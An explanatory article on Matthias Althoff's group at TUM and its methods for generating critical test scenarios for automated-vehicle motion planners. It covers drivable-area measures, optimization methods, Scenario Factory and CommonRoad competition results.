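# Matthias Althoff's group on generating critical test scenarios for automated vehicles

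## What makes a driving scenario critical?

Matthias Althoff is a professor at the Technical University of Munich who works on the safety of automated vehicles. *Looking into the Future* (2022), an article in the university's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, describes him as the developer of software that anticipates traffic situations within a fraction of a second so that the car can avoid collisions. His group also writes testing software that takes a recorded or simulated traffic situation, usually a harmless one, and moves the surrounding vehicles until the automated vehicle has very little room left. The aim is to give developers short, difficult situations for testing their software before it is used on the road.

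The software under test is the motion planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. A developer can test it entirely in simulation. The simulator supplies a scenario, which consists of a road, a starting state for the vehicle under test, and the movements of all other road users. The planner proposes a motion, and the simulator checks it for collisions. Cameras and object recognition play no part, so the group's definition of a critical scenario is narrower than the usual one. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call a scenario critical if it carries a potential risk of harm that needs explicit consideration. Such a scenario can include glare that blinds a camera. In Althoff's group, criticality means how hard it is to get through a scenario without a collision, which depends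 on geometry and vehicle dynamics.

### Distance driven as a test

The obvious alternative is to drive a great deal and count what goes wrong. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (2018), the paper that began this line of work, Althoff and Lutz write that 440 million km of driving would be needed to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles perform better than humans. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016) from the death rate on American roads.

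That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Call it F, so that F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as the average human driver gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be so large that such a vehicle would have this much luck only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles,

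which is about 440 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need some 12.5 years. Althoff and Lutz add that the calculation assumes unchanged software throughout, and any change would prolong the test.

Kalra and Paddock claim only that 275 million miles without a death would show a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers. For reported injuries, the equivalent demonstration would take 3.9 million miles without one. Even a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, and would have only about a 9% chance of finishing without any. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test that allows for deaths and can still establish a 20% improvement would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting it, or 11 billion for an 80% chance.

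Driverless fleets have since covered distances that seemed unrealistic in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla's much smaller service had passed one million unsupervised miles by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Because that figure combines serious injuries and deaths, it can't be used to answer RAND's question about deaths.

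So one company, at least, has now driven that distance. But Waymo's cars drove it in the cities where the company already runs a ride-hailing service, and Waymo itself describes the data as a retrospective validation. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before release. Their objection still holds for that question, especially for a team that changes its planner every few weeks.

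Simulated miles cost less than real ones but are no more informative, because most driving is uneventful. In 2013, Americans drove about 1.3 million miles for each reported injury. Klischat (2023), in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that Althoff supervised, considers simulating hundreds of millions of kilometres intractable. Testing every combination of parameters is also impractical, since eight parameters with ten possible values each already yield 100 million scenarios. Testers therefore have to select the difficult scenarios, which requires a measure of difficulty.

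### Accidents and time-to-collision

Accidents are a poor measure of a scenario's difficulty because they also depend on the skill of whoever is driving. Klischat and Althoff reject this measure in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2019) because an accident "might have been easily avoided". For example, a planner that runs into a parked car on an empty road has a fault, but the scenario was trivial. A good driver can also avoid an accident in a very difficult scenario.

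Time-to-collision avoids that confusion. It is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present motion, and several researchers have searched for test scenarios that make it short. However, it considers only this one assumed motion and ignores all others. If a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 45 m ahead, the time-to-collision is 3 s, even if the next lane is free and the car could steer around the vehicle. A lorry blocking that lane would not change the value. Time-to-collision also doesn't account for the car's ability to stop within 22.5 m by braking at 5 m/s².

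Klischat notes that measures of this kind typically capture a single type of threat, but mentions as an exception that some researchers use optimal control to find the smallest input, such as braking or steering, that avoids a collision. Others besides Althoff's group have therefore looked beyond a single trajectory. The group's own contribution was to measure the whole space of collision-free motions.

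### The space left to drive in

A vehicle's state is its position and velocity. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the vehicle can reach from its starting state, within limits on acceleration and braking, without leaving the road or hitting something on the way. The positions in this set form the drivable area at that time. The area profile lists the size of the drivable area at each time step of the scenario. Klischat and Althoff used steps of 0.1 s over 3 s and allowed the vehicle under test at most 5 m/s² of acceleration.

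In one dimension, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. After t seconds, the same car, starting at 15 m/s and braking or accelerating at up to 5 m/s², can be anywhere between 15t − 2.5t² and 15t + 2.5t² metres ahead. The table compares an open road with one where the rear of a stationary vehicle is 45 m ahead of the car's starting point, ignoring the car's length.

| Time | After full braking | After full acceleration | Range on an open road | Range with the stationary vehicle |
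|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12.5 m | 17.5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 40 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 3 s | 22.5 m | 67.5 m | 45 m | 22.5 m |

At 3 s, the obstacle has halved the range of distances the car can cover. Time-to-collision uses only the midpoint of the full range, the 45 m the car covers if it neither brakes nor accelerates.

The last column still includes positions from which the car cannot stop in time. A car that is 44 m ahead after 3 s has not hit anything yet, but it is moving too fast to stop in the remaining metre. The group therefore uses what it calls the anticipated reachable set, which also excludes states that lead to a collision later in the scenario. If the calculation continues until the car could have stopped, the furthest position at 3 s from which it can still stop in time is about 40.5 m, and the range shrinks from 22.5 m to 18 m. If the scenario ends at exactly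 3 s, positions beyond 40.5 m are not excluded.

On a real road, the range becomes an area, which can split into separate regions. *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes* (Söntges and Althoff, 2018) gives an example in which the vehicle under test follows a slower car while another approaches in the opposite lane. After 3 s, the drivable area includes one region behind the slower car and another in front of it, so it covers both braking and overtaking without anyone having listed the two manoeuvres. The passage between the oncoming car and the overtaken one is narrow. Althoff and Lutz illustrate how sensitive such passages are with a deliberately simple row of static obstacles, in which slightly enlarging just one obstacle turns an easy planning problem into a hard one.

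Althoff came up with the idea of using this area to make scenarios critical, according to the statement of contributions in Klischat's thesis. Söntges and Althoff had already suggested the area's size as a measure of risk, and Althoff and Lutz were the first to build scenarios around it. Klischat developed the later algorithms. These repair scenarios in which other vehicles collide with each other, and they avoid searching over vehicles that cannot affect the outcome.

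The main advantage of this definition is that it doesn't involve a planner. The area depends on the road, the starting state, the movements of other road users and the assumed limits of the vehicle. A tester can therefore compute it once and run several planners, or successive versions of the same one, through an identical scenario. A scenario found by watching one planner fail reflects that planner's weaknesses, so it is a poor test for another. The drawback, which Klischat acknowledges, is efficiency. Falsification, a search that reacts to how a planner behaves, will usually find the failures of one particular planner faster.

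Criticality measured this way does not depend on the planner, but it still depends on the vehicle. Söntges and Althoff assumed acceleration limits of 10 m/s² in their overtaking example, twice the 2019 value. With that limit, the car in the table could stop in 11.25 m. Its range at 3 s with the stationary vehicle ahead would be 33.75 m instead of 22.5 m, so the scenario would look considerably easier with the same traffic.

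The measure also omits probability by design. Klischat argues that automated vehicles must handle even highly unlikely scenarios safely, because approving them demands such high confidence. This is defensible when the goal is to find weaknesses, but no number of such tests can yield an accident rate, which the 275 million miles were meant to establish.

### What a small area proves, and an empty one

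The whole approach depends on the idea that a small drivable area makes planning hard. Klischat calls this an assumption and gives two reasons for it. First, many planners try a finite sample of motions and keep the best, so they may miss a narrow passage between obstacles even when it is the only way through. Second, a small area can indicate that many obstacles surround the vehicle, and the planner must consider them all at once.

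Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that the link holds in general. A car in a single lane between walls, following another car at the same steady speed, has a small drivable area, yet keeping its speed is a good plan. A planner that does not sample may have no difficulty with such a narrow corridor. Two scenarios can also have drivable areas of equal size but different shape, one a single open patch and the other split by a gap that the vehicle must hit at exactly the right moment. And because the drivable area discards velocities, a position counts the same whether the vehicle can arrive there at many speeds or at only one. In their 2019 experiments, Klischat and Althoff measured how far the area shrank and how quickly the search got there, but they did not test a motion planner on the resulting scenarios, so the experiments do not settle the matter.

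Klischat and Althoff write that by generating only scenarios with some drivable area left, they "ensure that a collision-free trajectory exists". Klischat is more careful in the thesis, describing the non-empty area as a way to "aim at" scenarios with a collision-free solution.

The careful wording is justified because the 2019 paper uses Söntges and Althoff's algorithm, which returns an over-approximation, a set that contains the true area and may be larger. The exact set is too complicated to compute efficiently, so the group simplifies the problem in ways that can only enlarge the result. They model the car as a point mass with separate acceleration limits in the two directions, which lets it slide sideways in ways a real car can't. They represent the car's body as a circle that fits inside its outline, with a radius of 0.9 m in their examples. They also round the edges of the area outwards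 to a 0.5 m grid.

An empty area therefore proves that no evasive manoeuvre exists for the predicted traffic, because the model allows every motion a real car can make and more. In a highway example, Söntges and Althoff start the vehicle under test at 35 m/s and then, with the same traffic, at 43 m/s. At the higher speed, the area is empty by 3 s. A non-empty area does not prove that the vehicle can escape. Suppose the only escape is a 2 m gap between two vehicles in the next lane. A disc 1.8 m across fits into it, but a car more than 4 m long does not. The user can guard against this error by adding a safety margin in front of and behind the other vehicles, as Söntges and Althoff did in the highway example, but the model still treats the car as a point mass that can slide sideways.

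They checked how much the computed area overestimates the true area by growing a tree of randomly sampled trajectories inside the computed area. The true area's boundary must lie between the region that the samples fill and the computed boundary. Because the trajectories belong to the same point mass, the comparison tests the rounding but not how far the point mass differs from a car.

Testers most need to know whether a scenario is solvable when a planner crashes. The planner may have failed, or the scenario may have had no solution for a real vehicle. A single collision-free trajectory computed with a realistic vehicle model shows that a solution existed and that the planner failed to find it. Another planner can provide this trajectory if it avoids a collision in the same scenario using such a model.

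## How does the optimization turn an easy scenario into a critical one?

The group published one optimization method in 2018 and another in 2019. Each takes an existing scenario and a target for its area profile, then changes the scenario to bring the actual profile closer to the target. Apart from optional weights, both papers minimize the same quantity:

cost = Σ (A(t) − A_target(t))²

A(t) is the size of the drivable area at time t, and the sum runs over all time steps. Althoff and Lutz set the target to 1 at every time step in all their examples, which leaves the vehicle under test hardly any room. Klischat and Althoff instead compute the drivable area with all other vehicles removed and multiply it by a factor γ between 0 and 1 to get the target. If γ is 0.2, the target is a fifth of the drivable area on an empty road.

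*Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation* (2025) lists the need for carefully designed objective functions among the drawbacks of generating scenarios by optimization. In Althoff and Lutz's objective function, late time steps dominate the sum because the drivable area grows with time. In the earlier braking example, the car's range on the open road was 5 m, 20 m and 45 m after 1, 2 and 3 s. With γ = 0.2, these ranges exceed their targets by 4, 16 and 36 m. The squared differences are 16, 256 and 1,296, so the last one makes up 83% of the total. Althoff and Lutz include a weight for each time step, which could correct the imbalance, but they set every weight to 1.

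The cost function can also favor a scenario with no drivable area over one with some left. With γ = 0.2, the target is 20% of the drivable area on an empty road. A scenario with no drivable area falls short of the target by 20% of the empty-road area, while a scenario with half of that area left exceeds it by 30%, so the first gets the better score. The program therefore needs a separate rule against scenarios with no drivable area. Althoff and Lutz include one. Klischat requires an area greater than zero at every time step, but the algorithm printed in the 2019 paper has no step that checks this.

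### The 2018 method: a linear model

Althoff and Lutz vary the starting states of the other vehicles and the starting speed of the vehicle under test. They keep its starting position and orientation fixed because moving the whole scene can leave the problem unchanged.

No formula gives the drivable area as a function of these starting values, so the program measures their influence. It changes one value slightly, for example the speed of one car, and recomputes the area profile. Dividing the change in the profile by the change in speed gives a sensitivity for each time step. The program repeats this for every starting value of every vehicle and adds up the effects:

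new profile ≈ old profile + B · Δx

Δx lists the changes to all starting values, and B is the table of sensitivities. With this approximation, the cost becomes a quadratic function of Δx. Linear constraints keep each speed between zero and a maximum and prevent the predicted area from becoming negative. Minimizing the cost under these constraints is a quadratic program, a standard problem with fast solvers. The algorithm applies the best Δx, measures the sensitivities again in the changed scenario, and repeats the calculation.

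A linear model is accurate only near the scenario for which the program computed it, so a large step can go too far. Suppose the area at the last time step is 60 m² and shrinks by 4 m² for every 1 m/s added to the speed of the vehicle under test. For a target of 1 m², the model gives an increase of 14.75 m/s. If the real area reaches zero at an extra 12 m/s, this step leaves the program with no area from which to compute sensitivities.

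It then switches to binary search. It halves the last change, in this example to about 7.4 m/s, and checks whether the area is still empty. It starts with the value that affects the area most and moves to the next one if repeated halving doesn't help. If no value works, it restores the scenario from before the last step. Once the area is no longer empty, quadratic programming resumes until the cost barely changes or the program reaches its iteration limit.

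Althoff and Lutz demonstrate the method on three examples.

| Example | Speed of the vehicle under test, before and after | Quadratic programming iterations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lane with a static obstacle | 20 → 44.8 m/s | 1 | 0.36 s |
| Two-lane street in Munich | 14 → 17.9 m/s | 1 | 5.56 s |
| Rural road with roadworks | 18 → 27.5 m/s | 7 | 35.40 s |

The first example contains no other traffic, so the program can change only the vehicle's own speed. It raises the speed to about 161 km/h, which makes the braking distance five times as long as before. Althoff's group considers the scenario almost impossible to complete without an accident at that speed.

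In a Munich scenario, a parked car blocks the lane ahead, and four other vehicles drive beside or behind the vehicle under test. The optimization pushes the vehicles in the right-hand lane closer together, so that they almost block that lane. The vehicle under test can still move into a gap, but it then approaches the next car too fast and has to evade again.

In the most elaborate case, on a rural road, roadworks block the lane of the vehicle under test for about 60 m while a wide lorry and a car approach in the other lane. The program moves the lorry into the narrow section and raises its speed from 8.3 to 13.5 m/s. It moves the car further back and slows it from 28 to 14 m/s. The vehicle under test now has to brake hard for the lorry, then accelerate through the gap before the car arrives. Slowing another vehicle down can evidently make a scenario harder if the delay makes it arrive when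 the vehicle under test needs the same stretch of road.

In all three examples, part of the difficulty comes from starting the vehicle under test at a higher speed. This is a legitimate way to test emergency manoeuvres, but a cautious planner might never have reached that speed in front of an obstacle. The shrinking areas therefore only partly reflect how dangerous the surrounding traffic can become.

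The linear model also assigns zero sensitivity to a vehicle too far away to touch the drivable area, because moving it slightly does not change that area. The model therefore predicts no benefit from bringing the vehicle closer, even if a large move would block the only escape route. It adds the effects of vehicles separately, so it cannot represent two vehicles that close a gap only when both move. Althoff and Lutz do not guarantee finding the most critical situation. They claim that most results are significantly more critical than the original, and that finding a comparable situation would otherwise take several thousand kilometres of simulated driving. They do not show how they arrived at that distance.

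### The 2019 method: a population of candidates

Klischat and Althoff leave the starting state of the vehicle under test unchanged, so all the added difficulty has to come from the traffic. Three numbers for each other vehicle alter its progress along its lane:

s(t) = s₀(t) + shift + (speed change) · t + ½ · (acceleration change) · t²

Here s₀(t) is the vehicle's original position along the lane at time t. The speed can change by up to 3 m/s and the acceleration by up to 5 m/s², in either direction. Together, these changes can displace a vehicle by up to 31.5 m after 3 s, in addition to the shift. The sideways motion is unchanged, so a vehicle that changed lanes in the original still does, but at a different point along the road.

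A candidate solution contains these three numbers for every vehicle. The program generates a population of candidates and improves it with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the cost of each candidate. Klischat and Althoff try two such algorithms. Differential evolution combines existing candidates into a new one and keeps it only if it is better than the one it would replace. In particle swarm optimization, a candidate moves even if its cost gets worse. Its next step depends on its previous step, the best position it has found, and the best positions found by others. Both algorithms can explore distant traffic arrangements that a local linear model would miss, although neither is guaranteed to find the best one.

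After a set number of iterations, the program interrupts the search to repair candidates in which other vehicles collide with each other. It considers only pairs whose lanes coincide, merge or cross, and measures their distances along the lanes. Whichever vehicle goes first in the candidate must still go first after the repair, with a minimum gap between the two at every time step. The gap depends on the size of the vehicles and includes a safety margin. (The printed inequality has the opposite sign and would impose a maximum gap.)

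Among all settings that meet these conditions, the program chooses the one closest to the original candidate. If two cars in the same lane are 2 m too close and only their shifts can change, it moves each car by 1 m. This is a projection onto the set of permitted settings, and a quadratic program can compute it. The paper calls it a linear program in its list of contributions but describes the quadratic version in the method section. Fixing the order keeps the calculation simple, though it rules out a repair that lets the other vehicle go first.

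The program then finds the most influential vehicle in the best candidate. For each vehicle, it divides the cost of the scenario by the cost of the same scenario without that vehicle, and it selects the vehicle with the lowest ratio. Suppose the cost is 400 with all vehicles present, 1,000 without car A and 500 without car B. The ratios are 0.4 for car A and 0.8 for car B, so the program selects car A.

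To narrow the search over the remaining vehicles' shifts, the program computes the drivable area with only the selected vehicles present. Adding more vehicles can only shrink that area, so a remaining vehicle matters only if it touches the area. For each one, the program calculates the range of shifts for which contact is possible and replaces any shift outside that range with a new one.

Consider a car that originally travels at 10 m/s and therefore covers 30 m in 3 s. Suppose the drivable area touches its lane only at t = 3 s, between 40 m and 50 m from the car's original starting point. Ignoring the car's length, how far back could it start and still get there? The largest permitted speed change adds 9 m and the largest acceleration change adds 22.5 m, so the car can cover 61.5 m. The lower bound on its shift is

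40 − 30 − 9 − 22.5 = −21.5 m.

A car that starts more than 21.5 m further back cannot reach the drivable area in time, so the program can ignore those positions. If the next selected vehicle cuts off the nearest 5 m of the drivable area, this lower bound tightens from −21.5 m to −16.5 m. The upper bound is 51.5 m, based on the strongest permitted deceleration. It includes a car that stops after 1.4 s and then rolls backwards, because the printed formula does not prevent negative speeds.

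Klischat and Althoff write that the automatic bounds and evolutionary algorithms ensure that the search can reach all relevant configurations. The bounds guarantee this only while the selected vehicles stay where they are in the best candidate, but the algorithm printed in the paper keeps optimizing those vehicles too. If one of them moves and opens up space elsewhere, an excluded position might become relevant, and the search would be unable to reach it, at least until the program recalculates the bounds.

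### An intersection and a highway

Klischat and Althoff tested the method on two scenarios from CommonRoad, the group's open collection for testing motion planners. The first is a hand-made urban intersection without traffic signs or lights. The vehicle under test approaches at 7.1 m/s, and three other vehicles barely restrict it. The search has nine parameters, three for each of the other vehicles. The program used 90 candidates and 45 iterations, recalculated the bounds every 15 iterations, and took 22.09 minutes.

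In the optimized scenario, a car from the left, braking at 2 m/s², ignores the right of way of the vehicle under test, which has to brake hard or swerve to the right. Klischat and Althoff acknowledge that the other driver would be to blame for a collision, but argue that the planner should still protect its passengers. That justifies using the scenario to test emergency manoeuvres, though it would be a poor basis for judging whether the planner obeys traffic rules.

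The highway scenario comes from a recording of traffic on US Highway 101. After removing irrelevant vehicles, Klischat and Althoff had 13 other vehicles and 39 parameters. They used 195 candidates and again 45 iterations, with repairs and new bounds every nine iterations. The computation took 201.7 minutes. At the start, the vehicle under test has enough room to manoeuvre, but after 2.6 s a car changing lanes and several others close by leave it little space. None of the other vehicles collide, despite the dense traffic.

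Particle swarm optimization achieved a lower cost than differential evolution in both scenarios. At the intersection, their costs were almost equal for the first 12 iterations, after which differential evolution barely improved. On the highway, differential evolution again converged too early on a worse solution. The cost also rose occasionally during the highway search. Klischat and Althoff attribute this to the repairs, because separating colliding vehicles can make a candidate less critical.

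Broader comparisons would suggest the opposite ranking. Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023), in *Particle Swarm Optimization or Differential Evolution*, tested ten variants of each algorithm and found differential evolution clearly better on average. The small number of candidates may explain the difference. Klischat and Althoff evaluated roughly 450 candidates per parameter at the intersection and 225 on the highway, while Piotrowski and colleagues allowed at least 10,000 per parameter on their mathematical test functions. Piotrowski and colleagues also report that in an earlier comparison, particle swarm optimization was ahead only when very little computation was allowed. Particle swarm optimization was therefore a reasonable choice for these short searches, but a longer search might favour differential evolution. Both algorithms also involve chance, and Klischat and Althoff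 do not report repeated runs that would show how much the results vary.

### How strong is the evidence?

The two experiments show that the program can handle crossing lanes and 13 vehicles at once, whereas the 2018 method was limited to simple, straight roads. They offer much less support for the claim that evolutionary algorithms find better solutions than the earlier linear model. Klischat and Althoff say they could not compare their method with existing work because no comparable algorithms existed, but they could have tested both methods on a simple road that both can handle. A comparison with random sampling within the same parameter limits would also have shown how much the search contributes.

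The paper's parameter table does not give a value for γ, so a reader cannot reconstruct the target or judge how close the optimized scenarios came to it. Even a close match would not show that the scenarios are harder to plan for, because the experiments did not include a motion planner. Two scenarios are also too few to estimate how often the method succeeds. The group addressed this in 2020 by optimizing 1,402 more.

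The 3 s horizon is better suited to the speeds in these experiments than to faster traffic. The vehicle on the highway starts at 14.85 m/s and can stop in just under 3 s at the assumed limit of 5 m/s². At 30 m/s it would need 6 s, so a 3 s calculation would miss many unavoidable collisions.

Computing time is a more practical obstacle, because the program must compute a drivable area for each new candidate. If the reported times refer to a single run of one algorithm, a candidate took about 0.3 s at the intersection and 1.4 s on the highway. The highway scenario had just over four times as many parameters but took nine times as long overall, even though the program tried only half as many candidates per parameter. Two scenarios are too few to establish a general rule, but the increase is consistent with the other drawback listed in *Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation*, that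 optimization-based methods scale poorly to high-dimensional data.

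## Can the method produce useful tests in large numbers?

The 2019 experiments covered two scenarios, far fewer than a developer needs. The safety standard ISO 21448 and UN Regulation 157 both require scenario-based testing, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out. Scenarios can be built from recorded traffic, but recordings are expensive to collect and usually cover only a few places. In *Scenario Factory* (2020), Klischat, Irani Liu and colleagues therefore use public maps and a traffic simulator instead.

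### From a street map to 1,402 scenarios

The maps come from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world. A tool called Globetrotter looks up populated places, where intersections are most likely, and converts their streets into individual lanes. OpenStreetMap often lacks lane-level detail, so the tool has to estimate how the lanes connect. It then marks every point where lanes split or merge and groups the points that lie close together. It treats each group as one intersection and cuts it out of the map with some of the surrounding road.

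Most intersections look alike, and the program keeps only the unusual ones. It describes each intersection by eight features, such as the number of crossing lanes and the angles between lanes. An isolation forest, an algorithm for finding outliers, then repeatedly splits the collection at random. An intersection counts as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

The open-source simulator SUMO fills these roads with cars, trucks and bicycles, whose drivers follow built-in rules for keeping their distance, changing lanes and crossing intersections. The program then picks a vehicle that was doing something interesting, such as turning, changing lanes or driving close to others, deletes it, and gives its starting state to the vehicle under test. The deleted vehicle's path shows that the simulated scenario had a solution, at least for SUMO's simplified vehicles. A solution is no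 longer guaranteed after the last step, in which the particle swarm optimization of 2019 moves the remaining traffic to shrink the drivable area.

Klischat and colleagues extracted 576 road networks from 46 cities in 8 countries and optimized 1,402 scenarios. Most scenarios kept 20% to 30% of their original drivable area. At an intersection in Pula, Croatia, the vehicle under test could originally turn right or drive straight on unhindered. After the optimization, two turning vehicles and a bicycle restricted its options. At another intersection in Putte, Belgium, the optimization split the drivable area in two. The vehicle had to deal with an oncoming vehicle if it turned left and with a bicycle if it drove straight on.

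The optimization therefore works on far more than two selected scenes, but the scenes differ mainly in their roads. The same simulator supplies the traffic everywhere, so drivers in Pula behave much like drivers in Putte until the optimization changes their speeds.

Computing the drivable area for every candidate was the slow part in 2019, so Klischat and Althoff developed a faster method. It divides the reachable states into small subsets, works out in advance which subsets a vehicle can reach from which others, and stores these connections in a graph. During the optimization, the program looks them up instead of repeating the same set calculations. Klischat reports that this takes significantly less time than earlier methods.

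### Scenario Factory 2.0

*Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) turned the fixed sequence into modules that users can rearrange. Separate modules download maps, simulate traffic, extract scenarios from recordings, increase criticality, run motion planners and search for failures of one particular planner. Users can choose between SUMO and OpenTrafficSim, a simulator that models human drivers in more detail.

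The main addition is a set of five simulation modes, which determine how closely a new scenario resembles a given one.

| Mode | What the new scenario takes from the given one |
|---|---|
| Resimulation | Each vehicle's type, route, and time, place and speed of entry |
| Delay | The same, but a vehicle enters later if its entry would be unsafe |
| Demand | The flow of traffic from each entrance to each exit |
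| Infrastructure | The overall traffic load, evened out across the entrances |
| Random | Only the road network |

In every mode, the simulator's driver models control the vehicles once they have entered. After repairing a fault, a developer can use resimulation to check whether the repair also works in similar situations. The random mode is better suited to looking for undiscovered faults.

Generating 60 s of ordinary traffic takes about 2 s, but that does not include the search for a critical version, which took at least 22 minutes per scenario in 2019.

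In many resimulated scenarios, the vehicles are on average about 10 m from their recorded positions. Finkeldei and colleagues consider this highly similar and take it to confirm that the scenarios are realistic. A 10 m difference may be small enough for studying traffic flow, but it is more than two car lengths and can easily open or close the gap that makes a scenario critical.

Another module starts from a written specification. Suppose a tester wants the vehicle under test to follow another car, move into the left lane and overtake it. The tester writes this as a sequence of scenes, each with conditions such as "in this lane" or "behind that vehicle". A method that Klischat and Althoff published in 2020 turns these conditions into constraints of an optimization problem. The solution contains the trajectories of all vehicles. If there is no solution, the specification cannot be met on that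 road.

This formulation needs many yes-or-no variables, which slow the solver down. In 2023, Finkeldei and Althoff removed them by first computing reachable sets to find where the vehicles can satisfy the conditions. Their version is faster and accepts conditions that do not fit into a linear optimization problem. Scenarios from either method contain what the tester asked for, but they need not be critical. Their traffic may also look artificial, so Finkeldei and colleagues suggest simulating the scenarios again with driver models to make them more realistic.

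### Criticality against realism

Such a simulation can make a critical scenario less critical. Finkeldei and colleagues downloaded eight road networks near the university's campus in Garching, filled them with random traffic and picked a harmless scenario in which a car ahead slows down to turn right while the vehicle under test drives straight on. The time-to-collision is 2.42 s. The optimization lowers it to 0.17 s by changing the starting speed of the vehicle under test. Resimulation raises it to 0.87 s, which they call a compromise between realistic and critical properties.

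How drastic is 0.17 s? If the car ahead kept its speed, the gap would equal the closing speed times the time-to-collision. Braking at a rate a removes the closing speed within a distance of (closing speed)² / 2a, so braking alone prevents the collision only if

closing speed ≤ 2a · time-to-collision.

At 5 m/s², the limit is 24.2 m/s in the original scenario, 1.7 m/s after the optimization and 8.7 m/s after resimulation. The true limits are lower because the car ahead is slowing down. In the optimized version, only steering could have prevented a collision, unless the vehicle under test was hardly faster than the car ahead.

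The return to 0.87 s does not establish that the optimized scenario was unrealistic. Klischat notes that the driver models in traffic simulators are designed for safety and smooth traffic flow, so they do not produce dangerous behaviour. Such models will tend to make a critical scenario milder, even one that a careless human driver could have caused. Finkeldei and colleagues define a realistic scenario as one likely to occur, but do not estimate how likely any of the three versions is.

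In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider a scenario useless if it is too rare to happen in the real world. They find that most methods for generating scenarios cannot make them both realistic and critical.

Klischat demands that automated vehicles handle even highly unlikely scenarios safely. This is a convincing reply for events that are rare but possible. A planner that misses a narrow gap in a contrived scenario may well miss one in ordinary traffic. The reply is weaker when the other vehicles behave as no driver would. Klischat and colleagues limit these vehicles' changes in speed and acceleration and forbid collisions between them, but each one follows a fixed trajectory. If the planner brakes hard, the car behind does not react and may cause a collision from which a developer would learn little.

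There are also practical reasons to weight scenarios by likelihood. Developers have limited time and would rather first fix a fault that appears every week than one that might never appear. A planner tuned to handle the strangest scenarios may brake needlessly in normal traffic.

Weighting also makes it possible to estimate a failure rate without simulating mostly uneventful traffic. The usual technique is importance sampling. The tester deliberately draws dangerous scenarios too often and then corrects for it, by multiplying each failure by the scenario's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 on real roads is a dangerous cut-in, but cut-ins make up half of the test. Each failure in a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the planner fails in 50 of 1,000 test runs, all of them cut-ins, the estimated failure rate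 is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or one failure in 100,000 scenarios. With unweighted sampling, the tester would need 100,000 runs on average to see a single failure.

The optimized scenarios do not allow this correction, because the particle swarm moves towards a target area and does not draw scenarios with known probabilities to divide by. Importance sampling also has a weakness, since it requires the real frequency of events that rarely appear in recordings. If cut-ins were ten times as common as assumed, the true failure rate would be ten times the estimate.

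### Do the scenarios expose faults?

Klischat and colleagues measured only the drivable area and did not run a motion planner on any of the 1,402 scenarios. They published the scenarios in CommonRoad, so others can run planners on them. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) explains that a short identifier is enough to reconstruct a CommonRoad planning problem with its road, obstacles, vehicle model and goal. Researchers elsewhere also use the format. For example, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes generating scenarios in it and running them with Frenetix, an open-source planner that samples many trajectories and picks the best.

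The largest published comparisons come from an annual CommonRoad competition. A planner has to reach a goal without colliding or leaving the road, and its motion must be possible for a vehicle model with the parameters of a Ford Escort. *Results of the 2023 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kochdumper, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Frenetix solved 130 of 230 previously unseen scenarios and a planner from Stony Brook University solved 116.

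*Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the Stony Brook planner on 360 scenarios with the 2024 winner, built by a team from universities in Munich, Aachen, Harbin and Karlsruhe. Both planners solved 131 scenarios, only the 2024 winner solved 112, only the Stony Brook planner solved 55, and neither solved 62. The 167 scenarios that only one planner solved are the most informative. In each, that planner found a motion that a realistic vehicle could drive, so the other planner failed at a task that had a solution.

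Many of those failures may have occurred because the planners were too slow, as each had six hours and two processor cores for the whole set. The competition also used traffic that reacts to the vehicle under test, whereas the other vehicles in the optimized scenarios of 2020 follow fixed trajectories. Neither competition report relates a planner's success to the size of the drivable area. The results show that planners fail on solvable CommonRoad scenarios but cannot show that shrinking the drivable area makes failure more likely.

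Outside the competition, Frenetix solved 1,539 (88%) of 1,750 scenarios from the CommonRoad database. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the 211 failures to infeasible scenarios, collisions and time-outs but do not give a number for each, so the share caused by planner faults is unknown.

Gao, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PlannerForge*, provide clearer evidence that CommonRoad tests can lead to improvements. Their system uses language models to generate scenarios, run planners and adjust the planners' settings. In a test with 400 scenarios, adjusting the weights in a planner's cost function raised its success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and reduced collisions from 19.0% to 8.4%. The adjusted planner solved about 79 more scenarios, so at least those had a solution. In a separate comparison using 200 requests in everyday language, PlannerForge produced 193 executable scenarios and Scenario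 Factory 2.0 produced 144. This comparison did not measure how difficult the scenarios were.

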